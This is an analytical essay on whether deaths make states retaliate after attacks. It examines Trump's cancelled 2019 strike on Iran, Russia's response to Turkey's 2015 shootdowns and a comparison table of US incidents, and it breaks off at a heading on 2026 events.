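Esper describes Trump as often eager to attack Iran until someone explained what it would involve. After the attack on the Saudi oil complex at Abqaiq that September, Trump again wanted the harshest option, but lost interest when Esper and General Mark Milley, Dunford's successor, explained how many extra troops it would require. They later told him that an attack would mean losing American planes, ships and troops, which also put him off. These worries concern the burdens of a war, including the further American deaths that a politician would have reason to fear, given Mueller's research.

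Fear of war is hard to separate from concern about the 150 deaths, because killing 150 Iranians was the most likely way to start a war. The War Zone argued that Iran would very probably have retaliated in kind. Trump could have talked about proportion while thinking about escalation, or he may not have distinguished between them. The December strikes do not settle which concern mattered more, since bombing a militia in Iraq carried less risk of war than bombing Iran.

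Tucker Carlson, a Fox News host whom Trump liked, had been telling him privately that using force would be crazy and that a war would end his chances of re-election. Senator Lindsey Graham urged Trump to consider a strike, but by the evening Graham was on a flight to the West Coast and could not be reached. Carlson's advice probably strengthened doubts that Trump already had. But it came in the days before the shootdown and did not stop the planning on Thursday, so it does not explain well why he changed his mind between seven and eight that evening.

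Some of Trump's aides suspected that the lawyers had sent him the estimate to get around Bolton. The suspicion may have been unfair, but it suggests that people who worked with Trump every day thought an estimate of deaths could change his mind.

There was also doubt about whether Tehran had ordered the attack. Keane said Trump had received information that Iran's leaders, including Qassem Soleimani, who led the Revolutionary Guards' foreign operations, were furious with the commander who fired. Pence said publicly that the administration was not convinced that anyone at the highest level had authorised the attack. If a rogue officer was responsible, bombing would have punished Iran for something its leaders did not want.

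Iran's leaders showed no embarrassment in public. Revolutionary Guards commander Hossein Salami said the same day that the shootdown carried a "clear, decisive, firm and accurate message", and President Hassan Rouhani later praised it. A government might celebrate in public an action it regretted in private. But planning continued after Trump voiced his doubt at midday, and Keane himself did not think the doubt had been decisive. An Iranian general later offered the Americans a similar excuse, suggesting that a US general or some operators might have sent the drone across the border on their own.

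### The plane Iran says it spared

The general who made that suggestion was Amir Ali Hajizadeh, head of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, which had shot down the drone. On 21 June he said that an American P-8 patrol plane with 35 people on board had been flying alongside the drone. He said that the P-8 had also entered Iranian airspace, and that his forces could have shot it down but did not, because their aim was to warn the Americans.

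Browne and Bozorgmehr (2019) report in *Iran said it could have shot down a US plane* that a US official confirmed a P-8 had been in the area, though in international airspace. They add that the US Navy configures the P-8 for a crew of nine. Roque gives a typical crew of eight and a maximum of 20, so Hajizadeh's figure of 35 is almost certainly wrong. The War Zone thought he had misspoken, though a higher number also made Iran's restraint look more impressive. Whatever the number aboard, Iran did not shoot down the crewed aircraft nearby.

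It is harder to know whether Iran spared the plane because of its crew. The War Zone's analysis of the images indicated that the P-8 was slightly closer to the Iranian coast than the drone, so distance alone does not explain why Iran fired at the drone and not the plane. Salami had said that no enemy who crossed Iran's borders would return home. If Hajizadeh was telling the truth, Iran made an exception for a crewed aircraft.

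But Iran may have had other reasons to choose the drone. It said the drone was spying with its identification equipment off and had ignored radio warnings, but made no such complaint about the P-8. The ambassador's letter to the United Nations did not mention a second aircraft. Hajizadeh told the story the next day, when news of the cancelled strike was already coming out and both governments had an interest in appearing restrained.

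If the claim is true, the attacker was using the casualty threshold too. After Pompeo's warning in May, Iran could show that it was able to destroy an expensive American aircraft without crossing that threshold. Trump thought Iran had done this, and told NBC that the Iranians had chosen an unmanned aircraft "on purpose" because they understood what would happen if they killed someone.

A state that picks an empty target to avoid a war is probably also trying to limit the crisis in other ways. Iran, for example, announced that it did not want to fight. A mild response may therefore be a reaction to such signals as well as to the absence of deaths, which complicates the comparison between attacks that kill people and attacks that do not.

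### What the United States did instead

After the shootdown, Trump authorised cyberattacks in place of the air strikes, according to media reports cited in South China Morning Post's *Trump's cancellation of retaliatory strikes on Iran over drone attack*. MPR News recounts that two former intelligence officials told Yahoo News that US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, had attacked an Iranian spy group that supported the attacks on the tankers. The Pentagon refused to discuss the operation. If the officials described the target correctly, the operation was at least partly a response to the tanker attacks, so it is an unreliable measure of how much the United States valued the drone.

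The same is true of the sanctions. Trump promised "major additional" sanctions for the following Monday, and Pence described them as a response to both the drone shootdown and the tanker attacks. The administration was already adding sanctions to force Iran into a new nuclear agreement and might well have imposed more even if Iran had not shot down the drone. On the six-step scale, the sanctions and the cyberattack both count as restraint.

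On 18 July Trump announced that the USS Boxer, an American amphibious assault ship, had destroyed an Iranian drone in the Strait of Hormuz. He said the drone had come within about 1,000 yards of the ship and ignored several calls to stand down. American officials said the ship's defences had jammed the drone. Iran denied having lost a drone.

If the American account is correct, the United States destroyed a drone a month after losing one, which looks like the matching reprisal that Schelling recommended. It killed nobody, and Iran's denial meant it did not have to respond. However, Washington presented the incident as the defence of a ship, not as retaliation for the Global Hawk, and a captain worried about an approaching drone might have done the same without that earlier loss. The incident shows that the United States would destroy an Iranian drone when no Iranian lives were at stake, but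 it is weak evidence that Trump would have ordered a bloodless strike on Iranian soil.

### Whether restraint invited more attacks

Some Republicans thought the cancellation would encourage Iran. Liz Cheney, a senior House Republican, said it was very dangerous to let Iran think it could destroy an American drone without consequences. "Weakness is provocative", she added. Bolton defended the president in public, warning Iran that nobody had granted it "a hunting license in the Middle East", but his memoir shows that he was dismayed.

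Bolton rejected matching the response to the harm. *John Bolton Is Still Mad That Donald Trump Wouldn't Let Him Bomb* (Boehm, 2020) quotes a review that describes him as a champion of "disproportionate response". The argument for it is that an attacker that expects to lose about as much as it destroys may find the exchange acceptable, and will be deterred only by the prospect of losing much more. A state that can shoot down $200 million drones and suffer only some additional sanctions has even less to fear.

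Later events give this argument some support. After the attack on Abqaiq in September, Washington blamed Iran, but Trump again did not strike. In December, a rocket killed the American contractor. This sequence roughly matches what Lin-Greenberg's "amplified aggression" would lead one to expect.

But the attacks had started before Trump cancelled the strike, and the sanctions that Iran was apparently fighting back against stayed in place. Iran therefore had a motive to continue, whatever it concluded from the cancellation. Bombing its missile sites would not have removed that motive, and might have led to attacks on American bases within days. The cancelled strike may also have deterred Iran somewhat, since it showed how close the United States had come to using force. Steny Hoyer, the Democratic majority leader in the House, praised Trump for not striking but thought that such reversals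 created instability.

The weeks before the shootdown may support the critics better than the months after it. Iran's allies shot down one Reaper, Iran fired at another, and the United States did not respond militarily to either. Iran then destroyed a much more valuable drone. Its leaders may have concluded that uncrewed aircraft were safe to attack, though they could also have been reacting to the growing number of American aircraft near their coast.

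## Russia and Turkey, October and November 2015

On 16 October 2015, Turkish jets shot down a surveillance drone, probably Russian, that had entered Turkish airspace near Syria. On 24 November, they shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber near the same border. Russia did not visibly respond to the loss of the drone, but after losing the bomber it imposed sanctions, sent air defences to Syria and bombed Syrian rebels whom Turkey supported. Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* opens with this contrast. The comparison is attractive because the same two states clashed in the same place less than six weeks apart.

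Russia had begun its air campaign in Syria on 30 September to support President Bashar al-Assad, while Turkey backed some of the rebels fighting him. Russian planes entered Turkish airspace twice in early October, and Turkey warned that it would respond if this happened again. Officials from the two countries had discussed the problem five times by 15 October, the day before the drone came down.

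### A drone without an owner

The Turkish military said it had fired after the drone ignored three warnings. According to UNIAN's *Turkey would shoot down planes violating its air space*, a Turkish broadcaster put the drone 3 km inside Turkey. Prime Minister Ahmet Davutoğlu told a rally the next day, "If it was a plane we'd do the same." Iran claimed credit in 2019 for sparing a crewed American plane, but Turkey made no exception for crewed aircraft and shot down a Russian warplane in November 2015.

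The US military said "all indications" were that the drone was Russian, according to The Peninsula's *Turkey shoots down drone* (2015). Defense One's *Did NATO Forces Just Down a Russian Drone Over Turkey?* (2015) reported that photographs appeared to show the wreckage of an Orlan-10, a Russian surveillance drone. But the Russian defence ministry said that all its planes had returned safely and that its drones were operating "as planned", according to The Quint's *Turkish Jet Shot Down Unidentified Drone Near Syria*.

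Three days after the shootdown, Davutoğlu said that the drone was Russian-made but that Moscow had told Turkey "in a friendly manner" that it was not Russia's. He suggested that it might have belonged to the Syrian government or to the PYD, a Syrian Kurdish group (Pamuk and Butler, 2015, *Turkish PM Davutoglu says downed drone was Russian-made*). UAS Vision's *Russia Denies Ownership of Downed Drone* reported that Denis Fedutinov, a Russian drone specialist, also thought this possible.

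If the drone was Syrian or Kurdish, Russia had lost nothing, and its inaction is not evidence of restraint. Russian officials publicly denied losing anything, although Lin-Greenberg writes that Russia "publicly ignored the incident". After that denial, they could hardly retaliate without exposing it as a lie.

If the drone was Russian, the denial fits Carson's argument that rivals hide their clashes to control them. Turkey helped by repeating the denial without challenging it, and Davutoğlu said he hoped relations would not suffer. Russia may have held back because it had disowned the drone, or may have disowned it because it had already decided not to quarrel over it.

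### Two deaths in November

Turkey said that it had warned two aircraft ten times in five minutes on the morning of 24 November, and that they then spent about 17 seconds over Turkish territory, going at most 2.19 km in. One left, and a Turkish F-16 fired at the other. Russia said its jet had never left Syria. The United States supported Turkey's account of the incursion, although an anonymous American official said the missile had hit the jet after it returned to Syrian airspace.

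Two Russian servicemen died after the Su-24 was shot down, though some accounts wrongly treat it as another loss without deaths. The mistake is easy to make because the missile killed nobody and both airmen parachuted from the plane.

The pilot was Lieutenant Colonel Oleg Peshkov. Turkmen rebels, from Syria's ethnic Turkish minority, shot him as he descended, according to VOA (2015). The navigator, Captain Konstantin Murakhtin, survived. Special forces followed his radio beacon and negotiated his release from insurgents, according to a New York Times report relayed in AKIpress' *Navigator of downed Russian plane says there was no warning* (2015). The other man who died was Alexander Pozynich, a marine in the rescue party, whose helicopter came under rebel fire. Meduza's *Surviving pilot of Russian jet downed by Turkey* (2015) adds that he was a contract soldier, not a conscript.

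Early accounts differed on how Peshkov died. DW's *Second Russian pilot rescued by Syrian army* (2015) reported that Russia's ambassador to France said jihadists had killed him on the ground. But Russia's general staff confirmed that ground fire had killed him. No later account suggests that he survived.

Syrian rebels, not Turkish forces, therefore killed both men. President Vladimir Putin still blamed Turkey, telling reporters in December, "They shot down a warplane and our people were killed" (Johnson's Russia List, *Vladimir Putin's Annual News Conference*, 2015). Turkey's connection to the shooting also went beyond its support for the rebels. Alparslan Çelik, a Turkish citizen and second-in-command of a Turkmen unit, said that his fighters had shot both of the plane's airmen, though one was still alive.

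Russia could not disown these losses as it had the drone. Turkish state media showed the jet crashing and its two crew members parachuting. About 10,000 people attended Peshkov's funeral on 2 December. The next day Putin opened his annual address with a moment of silence and spoke to the widows of Peshkov and Pozynich, who were in the hall, according to TASS's *Putin starts state of the nation address with moment of silence*.

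### Sanctions and air defences

Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov ruled out war within about a day. "We're not going to wage a war against Turkey", he said, in a remark quoted by Bertrand, in *Russia is already exacting its revenge on Turkey*. Russia then took the following measures over the course of a week:

| Date (2015) | Russian response | Step on the six-step scale |
|---|---|---|
| 24–25 November | Putin calls the shootdown a "stab in the back"; Lavrov cancels a visit to Turkey | Protest |
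| 25 November | Russia warns its citizens not to visit Turkey | Economic pressure, short of formal sanctions |
| 25 November | Russian aircraft bomb rebels in Latakia province | Kinetic attack, but in Syria |
| 25–26 November | Russia announces S-400 air-defence missiles for its Syrian base and moves the missile cruiser *Moskva* to the coast nearby | Show of force |
| 26 November | The defence ministry cuts contacts with the Turkish military | Protest |
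| 27 November | Lavrov announces the end of visa-free travel from 1 January | Sanctions |
| 28 November | Putin bans charter flights and package holidays to Turkey, and restricts imports, Turkish firms and the hiring of Turkish workers | Sanctions |
| 30 November | The government lists Turkish foods that it will ban from 1 January | Sanctions |

The S-400s were a serious military measure even though Russia did not fire them at Turkey. Their base was about 30 miles from the Turkish border, and Russia warned that it would shoot down anything that threatened its planes. In December, Putin said that Russia had sent more warplanes and that Turkish aircraft used to violate Syrian airspace all the time, adding, "Let them try it now." Turkey had therefore lost some of its freedom to fly over Syria.

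Russia's economic measures were selective. It banned Turkish poultry but not beef, and oranges but not lemons, according to bne IntelliNews' *Moscow also faces high cost of trade war with Ankara*, which reported that more than 1,250 Turkish trucks had been stuck at the border. The food sanctions covered trade worth an estimated $765 million, according to bne IntelliNews' *Terrorism, bread and babies in Russia's sights for 2016, Putin tells nation*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish economy risks losing $9 billion over Russia crisis* reported that Turkey's deputy prime minister, Mehmet Şimşek, put the possible damage at $9 billion if relations broke down completely.

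Tourism suffered most visibly. About 184,000 Russians visited Turkey in the first half of 2016, 87 percent fewer than a year earlier. Russian tour operators estimated the drop cost Turkey $840 million, according to The Moscow Times (2016). Over 2016 as a whole, Russian arrivals fell by 76 percent to 866,256, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkey's tourism revenue falls 29.7 pct in 2016*.

Russia's response caused only part of Turkey's losses. Russian arrivals had already dropped from 4.5 million in 2014 to 3.6 million in 2015, according to Daily Sabah (2017), and the sanctions came only at the end of 2015. The IMF's *Turkey's Economy Hit By Declining Tourism* (2017) estimated that the slump in tourism took about one percentage point off Turkish growth in 2016, but attributed the slump partly to terrorist attacks, which had driven away many Europeans.

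Turkey probably lost far more money than the jet was worth. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, defended the sanctions as "in line with this threat", according to Egypt Independent's *Putin, citing national security, signs Turkey sanctions decree*. In his December address, Putin warned that Turkey would not get away with "nothing but a ban on tomato imports", as Hobson (2015) reported. But he also said that Russia would not engage in "saber-rattling", and his specific threat was of harsher sanctions, according to Schumacher's *Putin* (2015).

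### The strikes in Syria

Russia did not attack Turkish territory or forces after the shootdown, but Lin-Greenberg writes that it launched air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria, which would make its response partly military. Many reports nevertheless described the response as non-military. Rappler, for example, reported two days after the shootdown that Moscow had "conspicuously ruled out" military retaliation against Turkey.

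Russia almost certainly bombed the rebels after the shootdown. Bertrand, one of Lin-Greenberg's two sources, reported that by the next morning Russia was bombarding insurgents in Latakia, including Turkmen. It is less certain that this was retaliation. Turkey had spent the week before the shootdown demanding that Russia stop its operations in the area, so they must already have begun. The Washington Institute's *Russia Will Want to Make Turkey Pay* also noted that Russian bombing had appeared to focus on north-western Syria, where Turkish-backed rebels held most of the territory.

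The bombing around the crash site is the clearest case of retaliation. Russian defence ministry spokesman Igor Konashenkov said that once Murakhtin was safe, Russian aircraft and Syrian rocket artillery had killed the groups responsible. The strikes were revenge on the people Russia held directly responsible for the killing, though Moscow may also have meant them as a message to Turkey.

The evidence about supply convoys is weaker, and Bertrand's article mentions none. On 25 November an apparent air strike set fire to trucks at Azaz, a Syrian town near a Turkish border crossing. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in wars, records reports of eight deaths, while VOA's *Pentagon Monitoring Reports of Aid Convoy Bombing in Syria* gave a figure of three. A Syrian monitoring group believed the planes were Russian, and an American official said the US-led coalition had carried out no strikes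 in the area.

The trucks' cargo is also unclear. Early reports described an aid convoy. But according to Daily Sabah (2015), the Turkish charity IHH, whose workers helped put out the fire, said that the trucks were not its own and that it did not know who had bombed them. The Syrian Network for Human Rights said the trucks were carrying food.

Airwars says Russia accepted responsibility for the strike, but the defence ministry statement it quotes reads more like a denial. The ministry said the pictures showed no craters or remains of munitions. It then made its position less clear by advising people not to pass off convoys of ammunition for militants as humanitarian help.

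Two days later another strike hit vehicles on the road to the crossing and killed up to five civilians, according to a separate Airwars record. Several sources blamed Russia. The White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation, said only that warplanes had attacked. According to a post supporting the Syrian government, Russian planes had hit a convoy bringing support from Turkey to al-Nusra Front, al-Qaeda's Syrian affiliate.

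Russia probably carried out at least the first of these strikes, though the Syrian air force may have done it. An Al Jazeera reporter at the scene on 25 November said that nobody had targeted that border area before, which is the best reason to connect the strike with the shootdown. If the two are connected, Russia responded to two deaths with attacks that hit Turkey's supply routes to its allies and killed Syrians.

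In June 2019 Trump seems to have held back from a strike because it would have killed too many people in response to the loss of a drone. The Russian government showed restraint toward Turkey but no similar reluctance to inflict deaths in Syria.

### Why Russia did not attack Turkey

Turkey belongs to NATO, whose members treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. After the shootdown, Turkey called an emergency meeting of the alliance, and Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg backed its account. Putin complained that the Turks had "immediately run to Brussels" instead of telephoning Moscow. Six American F-15 fighters had also arrived in Turkey earlier that month to help protect its airspace, so a Russian raid on a Turkish air base could have led to a fight with American pilots within minutes.

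Russia also did not want to jeopardise its war in Syria. Its supply ships from the Black Sea had to pass through the Turkish straits, which Turkey could close to Russian warships if the two countries went to war. The analyst Ian Bremmer told Bertrand that Putin had used harsh rhetoric before but had "broader interests to play for".

Trade gave Russia a way to punish Turkey without bombing it. It also gave Russia a reason for restraint, because a war would have cost big Russian companies much more than a ban on oranges. Business with Turkey earned Russia around $15 billion a year, according to Carnegie Endowment (2015), which argued that even sanctions would hurt Russia. GMF's *An Expensive Fight for Russia and Turkey* predicted that they would raise Russian prices. Alexander Shokhin, who led the main lobby for Russian big business, said the response should be economic and humanitarian, "not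 military", according to bne IntelliNews' *Kremlin mulls retaliation as media machine cranks into gear*.

Finally, Russia could hurt Turkey's allies, the Syrian rebels, without attacking Turkey. No treaty obliged anyone to defend the rebels, and Russia was already bombing them. Few governments that lose an aircraft have such a convenient substitute target within range. Without one, Putin might have had to choose between sanctions alone and an attack on a NATO member. He would probably still have chosen sanctions, but his response would have looked much milder.

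None of these reasons depended on the number of Russian deaths. They applied in October too, so they might have kept Russia from attacking Turkey over the drone even if Moscow had acknowledged it and badly wanted revenge.

### The reconciliation of 2016

Relations stayed bad for about seven months. Russia called on Turkey to arrest Çelik, and the Turkish authorities detained him in March 2016 but dropped the charges in May. In June President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan wrote to Putin, expressing sympathy and "deep condolences" to the family of the dead pilot. Turkey also reopened an investigation into military personnel involved in the shootdown.

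After the failed coup in July 2016, Erdoğan said that the authorities had arrested the two pilots who shot down the jet. He said they were suspected members of the Gülen movement, which his government blamed for the coup. This let him distance himself from the shootdown, which his government had defended for months.

Putin had begun lifting restrictions by early August, and Russian tourists started to return. The two governments then agreed to normalise relations, according to DW's *Turkey tourism in crisis*. Turkey had many economic reasons to make peace, so the letter does not prove that the deaths were the main obstacle. But Erdoğan had to make a public gesture over the deaths, whereas the drone required none because nobody admitted to having lost it.

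### How much the pair can prove

Russia responded differently to the two shootdowns, as Lin-Greenberg's theory of remote-controlled restraint would predict, but the cases differ in many ways besides the deaths. Russia denied owning the drone but acknowledged the jet at once. The jet, a bomber, was also much more valuable than the small surveillance drone. The drone came down inside Turkey, whereas the jet crashed in Syria after crossing Turkish territory for only about 17 seconds, even by Turkey's account, so Russia had a stronger case for calling itself the victim when it lost the jet.

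The quarrel had also grown since October. On 19 November Turkey summoned the Russian ambassador over the bombing of Turkmen areas and warned that it would not be indifferent to attacks on them. If Turkey had shot down a second drone that week, Russia might have reacted more strongly than it did to the first.

Putin's explanation of his anger supports more than one theory. He mentioned the dead men repeatedly at his December news conference. But he also said that, apart from their deaths, he was upset because he had offered to help Turkey on sensitive matters and Turkish leaders had never asked him to avoid the Turkmen areas. He might have felt just as betrayed if both airmen had come home. The two incidents don't establish whether the loss of life or the presence of a crew accounts for the difference in Russia's response, since the Su-24 incident involved both.

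This comparison is consistent with all three versions of the claim about casualties. A strict threshold permits a military response once people have died but does not require one, so Russia's decision not to attack Turkey does not contradict it. The case counts against a stronger assumption, common in talk of red lines, that a death will force a government to attack the state it blames. Russia lost two men in public view, accused Turkey of a war crime, and had the weapons to strike back, but it chose instead to ban imports of Turkish fruit and bomb Syrians.

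## Comparing incidents with and without deaths

The cancelled strike on Iran in 2019 and Russia's quarrel with Turkey in 2015 are only two episodes, and each had several causes. A larger set of incidents can show how often governments break the pattern, and in what circumstances. The table sorts attacks on the United States by whether they killed anyone on the US side and whether the United States responded with military force.

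| | No military retaliation | Military retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Attack killed someone | October 1962: U-2 shot down over Cuba, 1 death, Kennedy waits. April 1969: North Korea shoots down an EC-121, 31 deaths, show of force. May 1987: Iraqi missiles hit USS *Stark*, 37 deaths, US accepts an apology. | December 2019: rockets at Kirkuk, 1 death, air strikes on a militia. March 2020: rockets at Camp Taji, 3 deaths (one British), air strikes. January 2024: drone hits Tower 22, 3 deaths, air strikes on more than 85 targets. |
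| Attack killed nobody | June 2019: Iran shoots down a Global Hawk, cyberattack and sanctions. January 2020: Iranian missiles hit Al-Asad, sanctions. March 2023: Russian fighter hits a Reaper over the Black Sea, protest. November 2023: Houthis shoot down a Reaper, no announced response. | August 1964: reported attacks in the Gulf of Tonkin, air strikes. April 1988: mine damages USS *Samuel B. Roberts*, attack on Iranian platforms and ships. June 1993: foiled plot against a former president, missiles fired at Baghdad. May 2026: Iran shoots down an MQ-1 drone, air strikes. June 2026: Iran brings down an Apache helicopter, air strikes. |

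No cell is empty, so a strict threshold is false, at least for the United States. It has used force several times after attacks that killed nobody. It has also lost dozens of people at once and not fired a shot. Deaths might still make retaliation more likely, but testing that requires attacks that resemble each other in most other ways. (The Su-24 does not fit neatly into any cell, because Russia bombed Syrian rebels and not Turkey.)

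### Militia attacks on American troops

The fairest comparison comes from Iraq, Syria and Jordan, where Iran-backed militias fired rockets and drones at American bases for years. The attackers, weapons and targets stayed roughly the same, but only a few attacks killed Americans.

In late 2019 militias fired rockets at bases housing Americans about ten times in two months, and the United States did not strike back. On 27 December around 30 rockets hit a base near Kirkuk in northern Iraq and killed Nawres Hamid, an American contractor who worked as an interpreter. Two days later American jets bombed five sites belonging to Kataib Hezbollah, the militia the United States blamed, and killed at least 25 fighters. Supporters of the militia then broke into the American embassy compound in Baghdad, and on 3 January an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, one of Iran's most powerful commanders.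 Hamid's death had led to Soleimani's killing within a week, though the embassy attack and American claims that Soleimani was planning further attacks also contributed.

Two attacks on Camp Taji, north of Baghdad, allow an even closer comparison. Rockets killed two Americans and a British soldier there on 11 March 2020, and the United States bombed five of Kataib Hezbollah's weapons stores the next day. On 14 March more rockets hit the same camp and wounded three Americans, two of them seriously, but the United States did not respond with air strikes.

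The longest series began in October 2023, after the outbreak of war in Gaza. By late January 2024 militias had attacked American forces more than 150 times. President Joe Biden responded with force fewer than a dozen times, usually against a few sites. On 28 January a drone hit the living quarters at Tower 22, a small American outpost in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 40 other people. Five days later American aircraft hit more than 85 targets at seven sites in Iraq and Syria.

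Luck had a lot to do with which attacks killed people. In October 2023 a drone crashed into a barracks at Erbil, in northern Iraq, but its explosives did not go off. If they had, Biden might have faced then the decision he faced three months later, after the attack on Tower 22. Whether a detonator fails does not depend on American politics or Iranian strategy, so this series of attacks is closer to an experiment than most historical cases are. It is an imperfect one because some militias probably aimed to miss.

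Between December 2019 and January 2024, militia weapons killed Americans in four attacks: the three in the table and a drone attack in north-eastern Syria in March 2023. The United States bombed militias or their Iranian sponsors within a week of each. It responded to fewer than one in ten of the non-fatal attacks in the months before Tower 22, although a single raid may have been a response to several of them. This is good evidence that deaths make retaliation more likely. The cause of death may also matter. In March 2021 an American contractor had a fatal heart attack while sheltering from rockets at Al-Asad air base in western Iraq, and Biden ordered no strike.

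But the United States did not always wait for deaths, even against these militias. Biden ordered air strikes in June 2021 and August 2022 after drone attacks that had killed no Americans. The militias were also safer to bomb than most opponents, and Biden still avoided striking Iran itself after Tower 22.

Kataib Hezbollah seems to have recognised that the deaths at Tower 22 changed its situation. Two days after the attack, and before the American strikes, it announced that it was suspending attacks on American forces. It said it wanted to spare the Iraqi government embarrassment, but it had shown little concern about that in the previous three months.

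### Whether injuries count

On 8 January 2020 Iran fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq, most of them at Al-Asad, to avenge Soleimani. The missiles killed nobody. Trump announced that no Americans had been harmed and that Iran appeared to be "standing down", and he imposed more sanctions.

About a week after the attack, the Pentagon said that 11 soldiers had needed treatment for symptoms of concussion. By February it had diagnosed 109 with traumatic brain injuries, most of them mild. Trump apparently believed there were no casualties when he decided not to retaliate, so his decision is not evidence of how he would have weighed a hundred injuries. When reporters later asked about the injuries, he said he had heard that the soldiers had "headaches" and that he did not consider this very serious. He did not reopen the question of a strike.

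His earlier threat had not depended on deaths. Four days before the missiles landed, he wrote on Twitter that the United States had chosen 52 Iranian sites to hit if Iran struck any Americans "or American assets". Iran did strike American assets, destroying aircraft shelters and other buildings, but he did not carry out the threat. Schelling thought an enemy would disbelieve this kind of threat over a small loss.

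The attack on Al-Asad also came at the end of an exchange. The United States had just killed Iran's best-known general, so Trump could accept a reply that killed no one and still feel that he had done better than Iran. Iran had warned the Iraqi prime minister shortly before firing, and American commanders had already moved many people and aircraft. Whether Iran meant to spare lives is disputed, and General Mark Milley said he believed the missiles were intended to kill.

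Other cases suggest that injuries affect the decision to retaliate when they are severe and known immediately. On 25 December 2023 a militia drone wounded three American soldiers at Erbil, one of them critically, and Biden ordered air strikes the same day. Yet the second attack on Taji also caused serious injuries, and no strike followed. Wounding a soldier seems to make retaliation more likely than wrecking a building does, but less likely than killing a soldier does. This pattern is more consistent with a gradual rise in the likelihood of retaliation as the harm worsens than with a sharp jump at the first death.

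### Deaths without retaliation

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. President John Kennedy's advisers had agreed four days earlier that the United States would bomb the missile site responsible if this happened. Kennedy chose to wait. He feared that a raid would start a series of reprisals between two nuclear powers, and he did not know whether Moscow had ordered the shot. (It had not. Soviet officers in Cuba had acted on their own.)

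The next day Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the Soviet missiles. If he had refused, Kennedy might well have used force after another attack on a surveillance plane, so a few more days of crisis could have put this case in a different cell.

North Korea killed far more people on 15 April 1969, when its fighters shot down a US Navy EC-121 surveillance plane with 31 men aboard over the Sea of Japan. Richard Nixon, who had been president for less than three months, considered bombing a North Korean airfield. His secretaries of state and defence opposed the bombing, and the United States was already fighting in Vietnam and did not have enough forces nearby to deal with a North Korean attack on the South. Nixon instead sent four aircraft carriers and resumed surveillance flights with fighter escorts.

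Still, Lin-Greenberg describes the carrier mobilisation as one of the more drastic American reactions of the Cold War and thinks the threat of military action was real. A two-column table hides the difference between sending a fleet and the silence that usually followed the loss of a drone, because both count as "no military retaliation".

Iraq caused the largest loss of the three. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. Iraq said its pilot had mistaken the ship for an Iranian one, and President Saddam Hussein apologised. The United States accepted this, and Iraq later agreed to pay about $27 million in compensation for the dead. Washington tended to favour Iraq in its war with Iran, and Ronald Reagan publicly blamed Iran for the dangerous conditions in the Gulf.

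The *Stark* case fits the instrumental argument for retaliation better than the argument from anger. If the attack was a mistake, bombing Iraq would have done very little to prevent further attacks, however angry Americans were. The case also shows how much retaliation depends on who the attacker is, since less than a year later the United States attacked Iran's navy over a mine that killed nobody.

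Attacks that killed one, two or three Americans led to air strikes on militias, but attacks that killed 31 and 37 led to none. This is evidence against the view that the number of deaths largely determines the response, although it may still matter among otherwise similar attacks. The comparison suggests that the attacker's strength, its relationship with the victim and its apparent intentions can easily outweigh a difference of 30 deaths.

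### Retaliation without deaths

On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the destroyer USS *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin and hit it with a single bullet. President Johnson sent a protest, added a second destroyer and ordered the patrol to continue. Two days later the crews reported another attack, and Johnson ordered 64 retaliatory air sorties against naval bases and an oil depot.

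The attack of 4 August almost certainly never happened. Sailors had misread radar and sonar in bad weather. But Johnson had reason to believe the reports when he ordered the raids, so the case still shows what a president may do after a reported attack without deaths. The difference between the two days was that the attack seemed to have been repeated, which made restraint look like an invitation to continue. Johnson was also running for election against a rival who called him soft on communism. One American pilot died in the raids, although the reported attack had killed no one.

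In April 1988, an Iranian mine damaged the USS *Samuel B. Roberts* and injured ten sailors but killed no one. Four days later, the United States attacked two Iranian oil platforms and several warships, killing more than 50 Iranians by most estimates. Two American marines died when their helicopter crashed. It was the largest American naval battle since the Second World War. Reagan had not retaliated against Iraq after an earlier Iraqi attack killed 37 Americans.

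The mine endangered people as well as equipment, though. It blew a hole of about five metres in a ship with around 200 people aboard, and the crew spent hours keeping it afloat. Iran had also been mining the Gulf for months. The response might have been smaller if the ship had been empty or if this had been Iran's first offence.

In 1993 the United States attacked Iraq after a failed bombing plot that did no damage. Kuwait had arrested a group of men in April with a car bomb that, according to American investigators, Iraqi intelligence meant for former president George H. W. Bush. On 26 June President Bill Clinton ordered 23 cruise missiles fired at the intelligence service's headquarters in Baghdad. He chose the middle of the night, when few people would be at work, but three missiles missed and killed eight civilians, according to Iraq.

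Clinton's strike refutes the claim that the United States retaliates only after deaths, but it shows little about how the country responds to attacks on technical assets, because the plotters had tried and failed to kill a former head of state. An attacker's intent can evidently matter as much as the result. If so, missiles that kill nobody should provoke a harsher reply when they are fired at an occupied building than when they are fired at an empty one.

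### Drones lost over the Black Sea and Yemen

The loss of an uncrewed aircraft is a clearer test because nobody is on board. On 14 March 2023, two Russian fighters harassed an American MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea and dumped fuel on it. The US military said one of them then struck the drone's propeller, forcing its operators to bring it down in the water. Russia denied any contact. The United States summoned the Russian ambassador, released video of the encounter and continued its flights. It took no military action, even though it could have shot down a Russian drone in return.

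The most obvious explanation for the lack of a reprisal is that nobody died, but the United States was also trying to avoid a direct fight with Russia over Ukraine. Kennedy had held back against the same nuclear power even after a pilot was killed. The collision may also have been an accident caused by reckless flying, which would have weakened the case for retaliating.

The Houthis had no nuclear weapons to deter retaliation, but the United States announced no military response after they shot down a Reaper drone off Yemen on 8 November 2023. When the United States and Britain began bombing Yemen in January 2024, the United States gave Houthi attacks on merchant ships as the reason. The Houthis brought down more Reapers through 2024 and at least seven in about six weeks in March and April 2025, when the United States was already bombing them almost daily. That campaign ended in May 2025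 with a truce under which the Houthis would not attack American ships.

American policy did not visibly change as the United States lost more drones. Washington never announced a raid as retaliation for the loss of a Reaper, and it gave another reason for each escalation. Some of the strikes on Houthi air defences may have been meant to protect drones on later flights, but that would not make them retaliation for earlier shootdowns, and the United States had to protect the aircraft in its bombing campaign anyway.

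### Drones and a helicopter near Iran, 2026

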